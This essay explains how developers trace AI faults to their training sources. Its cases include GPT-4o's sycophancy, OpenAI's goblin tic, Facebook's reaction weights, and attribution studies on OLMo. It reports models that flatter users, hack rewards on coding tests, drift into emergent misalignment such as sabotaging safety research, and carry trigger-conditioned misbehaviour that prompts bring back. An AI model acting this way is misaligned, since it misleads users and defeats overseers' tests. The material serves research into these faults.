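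By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday, while its engineers were still working out the cause, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May it gave a fuller explanation, that several changes had acted together.

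OpenAI called that explanation an "early assessment" and said only that each change "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. The rollback can't show which change mattered, because it removed all of them together. Engineers could test the thumbs signal by retraining the update without it and changing nothing else, much as Obermeyer and colleagues changed only the label in the health algorithm. OpenAI did not report doing this. Its account is plausible and comes from people who could see the training records, but the weighting is still only a suspected cause.

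### The goblins

The overuse of "goblin" emerged more slowly. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. This did not seem especially alarming, but the company looked again after a bigger increase with GPT-5.4.

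This time the engineers found that the goblins clustered. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the responses' goblin mentions. Per response, that is about 78 times the rate elsewhere:

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

If the models had picked up a fashion from the internet, the goblins would probably have been spread more evenly. But the clustering alone did not show that training was the cause, because the Nerdy personality had its own system prompt. That prompt told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension, which might produce a few goblins by itself.

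Next the engineers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare how each reward signal had scored answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning. They compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task without those words. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

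If mentioning goblins had no effect on the reward, answers that mentioned them would probably have scored higher in about half of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't report the number of datasets or the size of the difference, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is. Because the comparison was between answers to the same task, the result can't be explained by some tasks leading to both more goblins and higher scores. But the goblin answers may also have been more playful in other ways, which the reward was supposed to favour.

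The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI tracked these mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. The company concluded that the habit had transferred from conversations with the prompt to those without it. The case seems to involve both misspecification, because the reward favoured a word that nobody had meant to reward, and something closer to goal misgeneralisation, because the model carried the habit into conversations where that reward never applied.

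The habit could also pass from one model to the next, because developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. When OpenAI searched the examples for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

A standard formula helps explain how a slight preference could grow in this way. As Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, set it out, the ideal result of training on a reward is

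new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / *β*)

where *β* sets how strongly training penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Suppose a goblin answer earns 0.1 more than a plain one and *β* is 0.05. Training then multiplies the odds of the goblin answer by e², or about 7.4. If goblins began in 1 answer in 10,000, they now appear in about 7. If the developer trains the next model to imitate those outputs and applies the same reward again, they appear in about 54. These numbers are invented and real training stops short of the ideal, but nobody in the example ever wanted more than a little extra playfulness.

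OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The drop is weak evidence that the reward caused the habit. If Nerdy users had started getting goblins at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about two thirds whatever the cause. The company also removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data.

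By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even with Nerdy conversations excluded. This fits OpenAI's account of a habit passed on through training data, and gives good reason to think that retiring the personality was not enough. But here too OpenAI did not report retraining a model with only the suspect signal removed. Its April post also did not report on a model trained from the start after both corrections, so the effect of the repair at the source had not yet been shown.

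### What the explanations added

To roll back GPT-4o, OpenAI needed to know only that the flattery had come with the update and that the older version was more balanced. It didn't need a theory of reward signals. This is about the simplest use of the idea that an abnormal effect has an abnormal cause, and the rollback protected users within days.

A rollback throws away whatever was good in the update. It also needs an acceptable earlier version, and the goblin case had no practical one because the habit had grown over several models. To return to a model without the habit, OpenAI would have had to give up everything else it had improved since GPT-5.1.

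Patching the prompt is even quicker. When employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed its habit of mentioning goblins, OpenAI added an instruction, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces. It forbids talk of "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. The model still has the tendency, and OpenAI published a command for starting Codex without the instruction. This is a good solution for a harmless tic. It would be a less comfortable one for flattery, because the instruction would have to be present in every product built on the model.

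The explanation mattered most for later models. Without it, OpenAI could have retired the Nerdy personality, seen mentions of goblins fall, and still trained new models on old text that contained them. In the GPT-4o case the benefit is less clear. Several of the company's promised reforms, such as testing for sycophancy and letting testers' doubts block a launch, would help whatever caused the flattery. Its plan to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction depends on the diagnosis. In the two-signal example, if a later survey lowered the flattering answer's feedback score from 0.9 to 0.6, flattery would win only when *w* passed 0.6. Engineers could then keep more of the information in user feedback without encouraging flattery.

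Bhalla and colleagues tested several repairs on faults they had planted themselves, so they knew the source. To give a small Llama model one of five traits, they rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts in an open fine-tuning dataset and similarly altered 5% of the preference data. One trait, called "Goblin Weave", made the model bring up goblins in about half its answers on a suite of standard tasks. The others were cheerfulness, conflict avoidance, formality and overconfidence.

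They then repeated the preference training with one of four countermeasures: cutting out words that expressed the trait, adding a prompt that asked for it, pushing the model's internal activity towards it during training, or subtracting a penalty from the reward. The last three reduced the traits fairly consistently. Cutting out words worked less well for broad traits like cheerfulness, which don't depend on particular words, and flattery is probably a broad trait too.

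Only cutting out words changes the place where the fault entered. The penalty, for example, replaces the reward *r* with

*r*′ = *r* − *λs*

where *s* measures how strongly an answer shows the trait and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. In the two-signal example with *w* at 0.45, the flattering answer leads by 0.68 to 0.62. If a flattery detector scores it 0.9 and the honest answer 0.1, a *λ* of 0.1 changes the totals to 0.59 and 0.61, and the honest answer wins. The engineers have not touched the faulty weight and need not even know about it. They do need to be able to recognise flattery, so this approach replaces the problem of finding the cause with the problem of describing the behaviour accurately.

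Developers can also look for faults in the data before training a model on it. Bhalla and colleagues compared the preferred and rejected answers in an open preference dataset called Dolci, using internal features of a language model that correspond roughly to concepts. The differences they found predicted the changes in the trained model very well across the whole dataset (R² = 0.9), but less well for behaviour tied to particular kinds of request (R² = 0.58). In some examples the preferred answer complied with an unsafe request, and the model scored lower on safety after training. OpenAI might have used this kind of inspection to find out what behaviour the thumbs data was reinforcing, though the inspection would not by itself have revealed how several signals would combine.

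### Changing the instructions and keeping the faulty reward

Sometimes developers know where the fault is but change something else. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) note in *Inoculation Prompting* that better scoring can be expensive or impossible, so they leave the flawed training signal alone and change the training instructions to ask for the bad behaviour. They remove the request after training.

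In one experiment, researchers trained a small model, Qwen 2 7B, entirely on programs that cheat by hard-coding the answer to the one visible test. They added an instruction to each task, such as that the code should work only on the provided test. When tested without that instruction, the model cheated less than one trained in the ordinary way. With two of the four instructions tried, it also wrote more correct programs than before training. This is probably because the instruction already accounts for the cheating, so the model learns less about cheating in general but can still learn to write code. The method changes the request to match the written objective during training, whereas developers usually try to change the objective to match what they want.

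*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two small models exploited a loophole in an arithmetic task almost every time when the prompt contained a hint about it, but almost never when the hint was removed.

In the best-known use of this method, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models trained on flawed coding exercises had learned *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the task. The models went on to reason about harmful goals and sabotage safety research. Researchers call this spread from a narrow bad habit to broad bad behaviour *emergent misalignment*. When the team used a prompt during training to tell the models that hacking was acceptable, the models still hacked but did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

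*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced this with a larger Llama model and 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so models passed by cheating. Models trained with the inoculating prompt scored about as well on tests of misalignment as models that had never learned to hack. Golechha and colleagues also tried to replicate the result but found no measurable benefit, so the method does not always work.

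Adding an instruction during training also depends on a correct diagnosis, although it leaves the source of the error unchanged. In another of Wichers and colleagues' experiments, a model learned to rate restaurant reviews from data in which every review that mentioned ambience had a high score. An instruction to rate such reviews higher prevented most of the damage, but instructions that named the wrong feature, such as food, did much worse. Small differences in wording can matter too. In another experiment, a model learned to agree with users about mathematics because the users in its training data were always right. Telling it during training to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct reduced this sycophancy, while telling it to "respond" that way did far less.

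A more serious objection is that the bad behaviour may still be there and return when a prompt triggers it. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with a prompt calling the model malicious and evil. The models then behaved well under ordinary prompts, but a prompt that merely said "You write insecure code" brought back some of the misbehaviour.

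Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that quite innocent cues could do the same. In the most striking case, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography and a large number of ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of tests that used the same answer format as the training data. Inoculation usually brought the rate close to zero. But when the researchers put the inoculating prompt back, the rate rose to nearly 100%, and even with the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters", the model often called itself Hitler. A different inoculating prompt worked much better, and only prompts very close to it brought the persona back.

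More familiar remedies also left misalignment that certain prompts could bring out. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and good conversations, it gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. A prompt asking for answers in the form of computer code raised the rate to 25.0%. Cutting the insecure code to 20% of the data lowered the rate with the coding prompt only to 22.3%. Further training on 10,000 good conversations worked much better, but the rate with the coding prompt was still 0.41%, about ten times the rate without it.

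These experiments mostly train models to imitate fixed examples, whereas Anthropic used reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues found that training GPT-4.1 on its own answers helped, but the model still gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when shown the exact inoculating prompt, compared with 21.6% when the training answers came from another model. The repairs reduced the harm but also made it harder to find, because a developer who tests the repaired model with ordinary questions may conclude that the fault has gone.

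Jose and Stastny found that a model's apparent acceptance of an idea can also mislead. They wanted to inoculate a model in advance, so that later training would be safe without a special prompt. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to expose flaws. The model appeared to accept this idea, even in debate and under hostile questioning. But when they then taught it to hack, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models (higher is worse).

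The same two papers contain the best evidence for repairing the source. Dubiński and colleagues trained control models on secure code, and their rate of misbehaviour stayed close to zero whether or not the prompt contained a cue. Jose and Stastny's models stayed well behaved when trained on exercises with the loopholes closed, and they had no hacking habit to contain. So developers can sometimes repair a model without finding the cause, but if they repair something other than the source, they have to keep checking for the old behaviour under conditions that resemble the original training. If they know the source, they know which conditions to try.

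### Facebook's angry reactions

People can also find a fault and not fix it, perhaps because it serves the system's owner. Facebook's former weighting of emoji reactions is often cited as an example, but it fits only partly.

In 2017 Facebook's ranking system began to count each emoji reaction as five likes, on the theory that a reaction showed a stronger emotional response. A staff member asked whether this would fill the feed with controversial posts, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of a Washington Post report on leaked documents. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had encouraged people to use the angry face on posts they disliked, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of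 likes, documents show*. Users who did so made the system more likely to show them similar posts.

From 2018, the reactions fed into a score for "meaningful social interactions". The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reconstructed the formula in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). The system predicted how likely the user was to respond with each type of interaction, multiplied each probability by a weight, added up the results and adjusted the total for how close the user was to the person posting.

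A like has a weight of 1, and a "love" or angry reaction has a weight of 5. A hypothetical holiday photo with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a "love" reaction scores 0.20 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.25. A hypothetical false political story with a 5% chance of a like and a 6% chance of an angry reaction scores 0.05 × 1 + 0.06 × 5 = 0.35, so it ranks higher. If engineers cut the weight of anger from 5 to 4, the story scores 0.29 and still ranks higher. The photo ranks higher only if the weight of anger falls below about 3.3.

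Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You*, which criticised the Post for suggesting that Facebook had singled out anger for promotion, gives the history of the weights:

| Reaction | 2017 | 2018 | End of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Love, sad | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Haha, wow | 5 | 5 | 1.5 |

Techdirt complains that the Post mentioned these changes only late in its article. By this account, the company first cut the weight of anger within about a year, but too timidly. In 2019 employees proposed reducing the value of reactions, but the company dropped the idea at the last moment. A staff member explained that "the voice of caution" had won, because Facebook did not want to distinguish between emotions. That view has some merit, since people also get angry about real injustice.

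Facebook also tried to treat the symptom by cutting the scores of posts its systems classified as bad. But some posts had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to reach the top of the feed.

When Facebook set the weight of anger to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing material and graphic violence, and were just as active as before. So by then the fault was probably not benefiting Facebook at all. The company wanted engagement and had reason to fear losing some, but it had tolerated the harm for about three years for the sake of a benefit that its data scientists did not find when they tested the change.

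Facebook's treatment of reshares provides better evidence of a deliberate choice. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that its data scientists had identified a part of the formula that promoted posts likely to be reshared in long chains. In spring 2020, Facebook reduced this part for civic and health topics, which helped to limit false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change. According to her April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was willing to test it, but not to launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact" (MSI was the engagement score). More than a year later, Facebook announced that it was gradually expanding tests of a similar change for political content.

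Zuckerberg had publicly described the 2018 formula as a way to improve users' well-being, even if they spent somewhat less time on the site. Internal memos show that the company also wanted to stop a decline in comments and other activity. The reshare boost was a misspecified objective for improving well-being, but it did serve the goal of keeping activity up. The engineers had found the part to change and had tested the change on some topics, but the person who could approve it everywhere had not agreed.

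Even an approved repair can go wrong. Narayanan notes that in 2020 Facebook cut the weight of a reshare from 30 times that of a like to 1.5 times, but left the weight of comments high. Since divisive posts attract comments, he thinks the change may have backfired, though no published evidence settles whether it did. In the invented example, a 1% chance of a comment worth 30 points would add 0.30 to the false story's score and put it back above the photo, even with the anger reaction weighted at zero.

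Narayanan accepts that profit explains part of Facebook's reluctance. In early 2021 the company built a model to demote posts that surveyed users considered "bad for the world". It worked, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker version. He also points out that the A/B tests platforms use to judge a repair can miss harms that affect everyone. An A/B test compares users who have the changed feed with users who don't, and it will quickly detect that the first group opens the app less. But if the old feed is damaging an election, both groups live with the result, and the test will show no difference between them.

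## Tracing behaviour to training stages and training data

Facebook's engineers could set the weight of an angry reaction to zero and observe the effect on the feed. A language model often has no single number to change in this way, because much of what it learns comes from hundreds of thousands of examples. But an investigator can run a similar experiment if she has the training data and the *checkpoints*, the copies of the model that its developers saved after each stage. She can test each checkpoint to see when the unwanted behaviour appeared, look for the examples that caused it, and retrain the model with those examples changed.

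Retraining a model can confirm a suspected cause, but OpenAI did not report doing this for GPT-4o. Outsiders can run this check only on fully open models, such as the Allen Institute's OLMo family and the related Tülu 3.

### Ranking the examples

*Training-data attribution* methods estimate which training examples caused a given behaviour. The most direct method is to remove one example, retrain the model, check whether the behaviour changed, and repeat for every other example. For OLMo 2's preference data, that would take 378,341 rounds of training. Researchers therefore use shortcuts, many of which start from the *gradient*. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss (the number that training lowers) changes as each model parameter increases.

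Suppose a model has only one parameter. Raising it increases the loss on a training example at a rate of 3 and the loss on a flattering answer at a rate of 2. Training on the example lowers the parameter, which also lowers the loss on the flattering answer and so makes that answer more likely. The product of the two rates, 6, is the *gradient similarity*. If the second rate were −2, the product would be −6, and training on the example would make the flattering answer less likely. A real model has many parameters, so the method multiplies the two rates for each one and adds the products.

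An *influence function* also allows for curvature, which is how fast the gradient itself changes. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, give the standard formula, which amounts to

influence = −∇*L*(answer) · *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(example)

where ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss and *H*, the Hessian, is a table of curvatures. If the curvature in the one-parameter model is 6, the influence is −(2 × 3)/6 = −1. The negative sign means that giving the example more weight lowers the loss on the flattering answer.

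*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explains why these methods have trouble with large models. Computing and storing a gradient with billions of entries for every example takes a great deal of time and memory. Each example's effect is also spread thinly across those entries, and a change in one parameter has no obvious meaning.

To compare methods of tracing behaviour to training data, Li and colleagues hid a small set of harmful examples in an ordinary training set and trained Llama 2 7B on the mixture. Among the 100 examples that each method ranked highest, planted ones made up 5.6% for influence functions and 42.5% for LESS, a method based on gradient similarity. The figure was 99.6% for their own method, which uses the model's internal activity and the gradients of that activity. However, the planted examples closely resembled the bad answers they caused, and the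 cause of a real fault may look nothing like its effect.

Different methods can also trace the same behaviour to different training examples. Schoenegger and Roth compared twelve methods on seven fine-tuned models and found little agreement between those that use different kinds of information, such as gradients and shared vocabulary. An investigator should therefore treat highly ranked examples only as possible causes until somebody tests them by changing them and retraining the model.

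### The mislabelled pairs in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, did carry out this check. They studied OLMo 2 7B, which in certain circumstances complied with harmful requests that it normally refused. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model almost never did this. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), it did so at a rate of 7.63% on 120 test prompts.

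Their method compares the model's internal activity on different answers. For a prompt *p*, let *r*₀ be the SFT checkpoint's answer and *r*₁ the DPO checkpoint's answer. The researchers fed both answers through the SFT checkpoint and recorded the activity at one layer, averaged over the words of the answer. If *ā* stands for this average, the change in behaviour is

*v*(behaviour) = *ā*(*p*, *r*₁) − *ā*(*p*, *r*₀)

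They calculated this for 150 prompts that brought out the unsafe behaviour, pairing an unsafe answer with a safe one each time, and took the mean. Each preference pair *d* in the training data got a similar vector:

*v*(*d*) = *ā*(prompt, preferred answer) − *ā*(prompt, rejected answer)

DPO pushes a model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, so this vector roughly describes the direction in which the pair pushes the model. The score of a pair is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

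score(*d*) = *v*(behaviour) · *v*(*d*) / (|*v*(behaviour)| × |*v*(*d*)|)

The real vectors contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the score works. If the behaviour vector is (3, 4), the vector (6, 8) points the same way, so a pair with that vector scores 1. A pair with the vector (4, −3), which is at right angles to the behaviour vector, scores 0. A pair with the vector (−3, −4) scores −1, which means it trains the model against the behaviour. The formula divides by the lengths of the vectors, so a pair does not score highly merely for producing a large change.

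Before ranking the data, Xiao and Aranguri tested the behaviour vector by adding it to the SFT checkpoint's internal activity. The unsafe behaviour rose from 0% to 29% in the circumstances they were studying and hardly changed elsewhere. This suggests that the vector represents that particular behaviour and not harmfulness in general.

The top-ranked pairs contained harmful requests, and the preferred answer complied while the rejected one refused. OLMo 2's developers had collected answers from 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them against a rubric. The highest-graded answer became the preferred one, and another, picked at random, became the rejected one. For these pairs the written objective favoured the wrong answer, so this was objective misspecification, although nobody had chosen to reward unsafe compliance.

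Xiao and Aranguri then changed 30,000 of the 378,341 pairs and repeated the DPO training from the SFT checkpoint. In some runs they removed these pairs, and in others they switched the labels so that the rejected answer became the preferred one.

| Change to the preference data | Unsafe answers, pairs chosen by score | Unsafe answers, pairs chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63% | 7.63% |
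| 30,000 pairs removed | 2.86% | 6.67% |
| 30,000 pairs switched | 1.66% | 4.96% |

Removing the highest-scoring pairs cut the behaviour by 63%, and switching their labels cut it by 78%. This is much better evidence than a ranking, because the starting checkpoint was the same and only the data changed. However, switching 30,000 random pairs cut the behaviour by 35%, so part of the 78% reduction may have come from disturbing the labels in bulk. Switching also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test from 72.5% to about 68%, however the researchers chose the pairs, while removing pairs did not cause this drop.

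The published error margins cover the choice of test prompts but not the variation between training runs. That variation may be considerable, because removing different numbers of random pairs gave rates between 6.67% and 8.18%. It can hardly explain a fall to 2.86%, but it may account for small differences between methods. When the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs, the cosine score did worse than both LESS and a language model that rated the toxicity of each answer. The cosine score did best at 30,000 pairs. Calculating it for the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the language model.

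The repair could also target the models that wrote the answers. One version of the method picked out four whose answers appeared unusually often among the suspect pairs. Removing every pair with an answer from any of these four models cut the unsafe behaviour by 85%. But they had written the preferred answer in more than 92,000 pairs, about a quarter of the dataset, so this was a far larger change than removing 30,000 pairs.

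The same vectors can help when nobody knows what to look for. Xiao and Aranguri scored random user prompts against random preference pairs and grouped those with similar patterns. One group showed that DPO had taught the model to put headings in bold, another showed that the model gave longer replies to "hello", and a third contained the unsafe behaviour. A person still had to read the groups and decide which mattered.

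### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

The filter that worked on OLMo 2 failed on sycophancy in Olmo 3 7B. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Camila Blank and colleagues asked the model 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly. They then challenged its answers in eleven ways, such as "Are you sure?", without suggesting another answer. The SFT checkpoint changed to a wrong answer 12% of the time, compared with 32% for the DPO checkpoint.

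The preference data did not appear to favour giving way to users. Among some 260,000 pairs, Blank and colleagues found only 11 in which a user corrected the model on a factual point, and in those both answers did what the user asked. A language model used to label all the pairs marked 5.93% of preferred answers and 6.41% of rejected ones as agreeing with the user's views. When only one of the two answers endorsed a user's false claim, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time. Anyone reading the data would probably have expected training on it to make the model less sycophantic.

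Blank and colleagues ranked the pairs with Xiao and Aranguri's method and removed up to 60,000 of them, but sycophancy did not fall. Their procedure differed from the original in that they measured the DPO checkpoint's answers with that checkpoint's own internal activity. Xiao and Aranguri had also tried this variant, and their behaviour vector became less effective, producing unsafe answers 19% of the time instead of 29%. A better vector might have found somewhat more useful pairs to remove.

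Another experiment makes it doubtful that any filter of this size would have worked. In about half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B generated the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B generated the rejected one. Blank and colleagues trained the model on random samples of these pairs alone. Sycophancy was 14.3% with 10,000 pairs, 27.3% with 50,000 and 31.1% with 75,000, the last about the same as after the full DPO stage. There were 125,000 such pairs, so a filter that removed 60,000 would leave at least 65,000. Most of the sycophancy would remain unless the removed pairs had a far stronger effect than the rest.

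Researchers call this a *diffuse cause*, one spread so thinly over the training data that no small set of examples accounts for it. A second selection method also supported this explanation. It picked the 25,000 pairs that seemed most likely to teach the model to give way, but training on them with Olmo 3's normal settings produced no more sycophancy than training on 25,000 random pairs.

Blank and colleagues then swapped the preference labels on the answers written by the two teacher models, keeping the prompts and answers the same. The trained model gave way 35% of the time when the larger Qwen model's answers were labelled as preferred, and 0.6% of the time when the smaller one's were.

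The mathematics of DPO suggests why this had such a large effect. If one teacher, *C*, writes every preferred answer and another, *R*, writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

reward(answer) = ln(*p*<sub>C</sub>(answer) / *p*<sub>R</sub>(answer))

where each *p* is the probability that the teacher would give that answer. When challenged, Qwen3-32B gave way 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6% of the time. If one treats every reply that gives way as the same answer, its reward is ln(13.6/0.6), or about 3.1. The reward for standing firm is ln(86.4/99.4), or about −0.1. Giving way earns more, even though the preferred teacher usually stands firm. This may be how the trained model came to give way more often than either of its teachers.

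That calculation is an approximation, and it doesn't explain how the model learned about challenges from data that contained almost none. But the ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates predicted the result fairly well across 15 models trained with different pairs of teachers (*R*² = 0.76). Results from the OLMo 2 family also help rule out the simpler explanation that sycophancy comes from preferring bigger models. The 7B model gave way more often than the 32B model, and preferring its answers produced a sycophancy rate of 17.9%, compared with 11.9% when the researchers preferred the 32B model's.

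There are exceptions. Qwen3-32B was about 2.0 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-4B and 2.6 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-14B, yet pairing it with the 4B model gave a more sycophantic result (29.8%) than pairing it with the 14B model (15.8%), so something else about the teachers must matter too.

The contrast between preferred and rejected answers also mattered. When Blank and colleagues used only the preferred answers for SFT, sycophancy rose less than half as much as it had under DPO. Six other training methods that compare preferred and rejected answers raised it at least as much as DPO did.

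A fault can therefore be spread across many training examples and still come from one design choice. An engineer who looked for bad examples in Olmo 3's data could read for months without finding the fault. With a record of which model wrote which answers, she could have tested a possible cause in a single round of training.

The swap helped diagnose the problem but would be a poor fix. It trained the model to favour the answers of a much weaker one, and accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 57.7% to 39.3%, partly because many replies no longer contained a clear choice. Blank and colleagues recommend a gentler change, which is to use teachers that are about equally sycophantic. Pairing Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-14B left sycophancy only slightly above its level before DPO and kept accuracy at 56.7%. They also suggest having a language model choose the better answer from those given by a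 large pool of models. Tülu 3's preference data was made this way, and its sycophancy fell slightly during DPO. But the half of Olmo 3's data that came from a similar process still raised sycophancy to 21%.

### The stage at which sycophancy appears

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same model. They tested Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B at every available checkpoint and concluded that preference optimisation is probably not the main cause of sycophancy, because most of the sycophancy is present by the end of SFT. On each of three tests, every model's score after SFT was at least 92% of its score after preference optimisation. Preference optimisation raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons.

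One of Yang and colleagues' tests resembles Blank and colleagues' experiment. A user asks a mathematical or medical question, gets a correct answer and disputes it. Olmo 3 changed to a wrong answer 60.5% of the time after SFT and 63.8% after DPO. The way the user disputes the answer can explain why this increase of 3.3 percentage points is so much smaller than the jump from 12% to 32%. In Yang and colleagues' test, the user always proposes a particular wrong answer, sometimes with an invented expert or journal article to support it.

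Blank and colleagues had also tried naming a wrong answer, and their results, reported in an appendix, agree with those of Yang and colleagues. The SFT checkpoint already gave way 97.5% of the time, so DPO could hardly make it worse. The first two rows of the table are from Blank and colleagues, and the rest are from Yang and colleagues.

| What the test counts in Olmo 3 7B | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
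|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a right answer when the user names no alternative | 12.5% | 31.6% | 33.0% |
| Drops a right answer when the user names a wrong one | 97.5% | 96.7% | 94.5% |
| The same, in mathematics and medicine | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Mathematics only | 46.9% | 53.5% | 60.6% |
| Medicine only | 86.7% | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Sides with an opinion the user has stated | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
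| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

Both teams' measurements can be right, because "sycophancy" covers several behaviours that arise at different points in training. An engineer who wants Olmo 3 to stand firm when a user asks "Are you sure?" should look first at the choice of teachers for DPO, but has to look at SFT or earlier to make it resist a wrong answer that the user proposes. On the opinion test, the largest increase came during the last stage, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which is not the subject of either team's main conclusion. Even the results on mathematical and medical questions moved in opposite directions during DPO, so the average of 63.8% does not show how either changed.

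The advice test is the most relevant to the man with the business plan. Olmo 3 offered emotional validation in 83.9% of its answers to open-ended requests for advice after SFT, and in 89.5% after DPO. People answering the same questions did so 19.3% of the time. If his assistant had learned the way Olmo 3 did, SFT would be the first stage to examine. Validation is not always flattery, though, since a sensible adviser might sympathise before explaining why the plan will fail.

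Yang and colleagues' 92% figure probably understates the effect of preference optimisation. It is the ratio of Tülu 3's score on the opinion test after SFT (84.8%) to its score after DPO (92.0%). A model that ignored the user's opinion would be expected to score about 50% on this test. If only the score above 50% is counted, the SFT checkpoint had 83% of the later model's sycophancy.

Tests on models that have had only pre-training are even harder to interpret. Before SFT, Olmo 3 dropped 78.4% of its correct answers in the mathematical and medical test. But a model at that stage has not learned to hold a conversation, and may change its answer because it fails to follow the exchange. Yang and colleagues filtered out many malformed replies, which reduces this problem but doesn't show that the remaining changes came from sycophancy. The test also uses only the questions a checkpoint first answers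 correctly, so the questions differ between checkpoints. Blank and colleagues gave all 49 of their models the same 1,000 questions, but these were easy ones that every model could answer.

Comparing checkpoints in order also favours the earlier stage. If SFT and DPO would each have produced sycophancy alone, SFT will seem to have caused all of it because it came first. To find out whether DPO was also sufficient, researchers would have to apply DPO to a model that SFT had not already made sycophantic.

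Yang and colleagues supported their conclusion by searching the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separated sycophantic from non-sycophantic answers, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. SFT and preference data had broadly similar averages, but Olmo 3 was trained on about 17 times as many SFT examples as preference examples. The four highest-scoring datasets were all SFT datasets.

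Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these scores do not establish causes, and they did not retrain the models without the suspect data. Caution is especially warranted for Olmo 3, because adding the direction to the model's activity barely increased its sycophancy. One typical example from the highest-scoring dataset is a word problem about a farmer who weighs his cows, so the direction may partly detect a cheerful tone or the presence of named people. Average scores can also miss the kind of cause that Blank and colleagues found, because DPO trains a model on the difference between two answers. The preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones on Yang and colleagues' measure in all three model families.

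In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang and colleagues infer that developers' choices of data may matter more than human raters' preferences. But the preference labels for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 came from language models or rules of thumb, so these models can't show what effect human ratings would have had. Some of the SFT examples also came from commercial models that had already been through preference training, and these examples may carry a fault that began in another developer's preference data.

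*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, provides more direct evidence about human raters. It compared preferred and rejected answers in three sets of human ratings. In one, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points. Because agreement is often right, the researchers also looked separately at claims that deserved correction. When users made unsound moral claims, the raters in one dataset favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while those in another slightly favoured the less agreeable one. What a model learns from human ratings thus depends heavily on who gives them and what the developer asks for.

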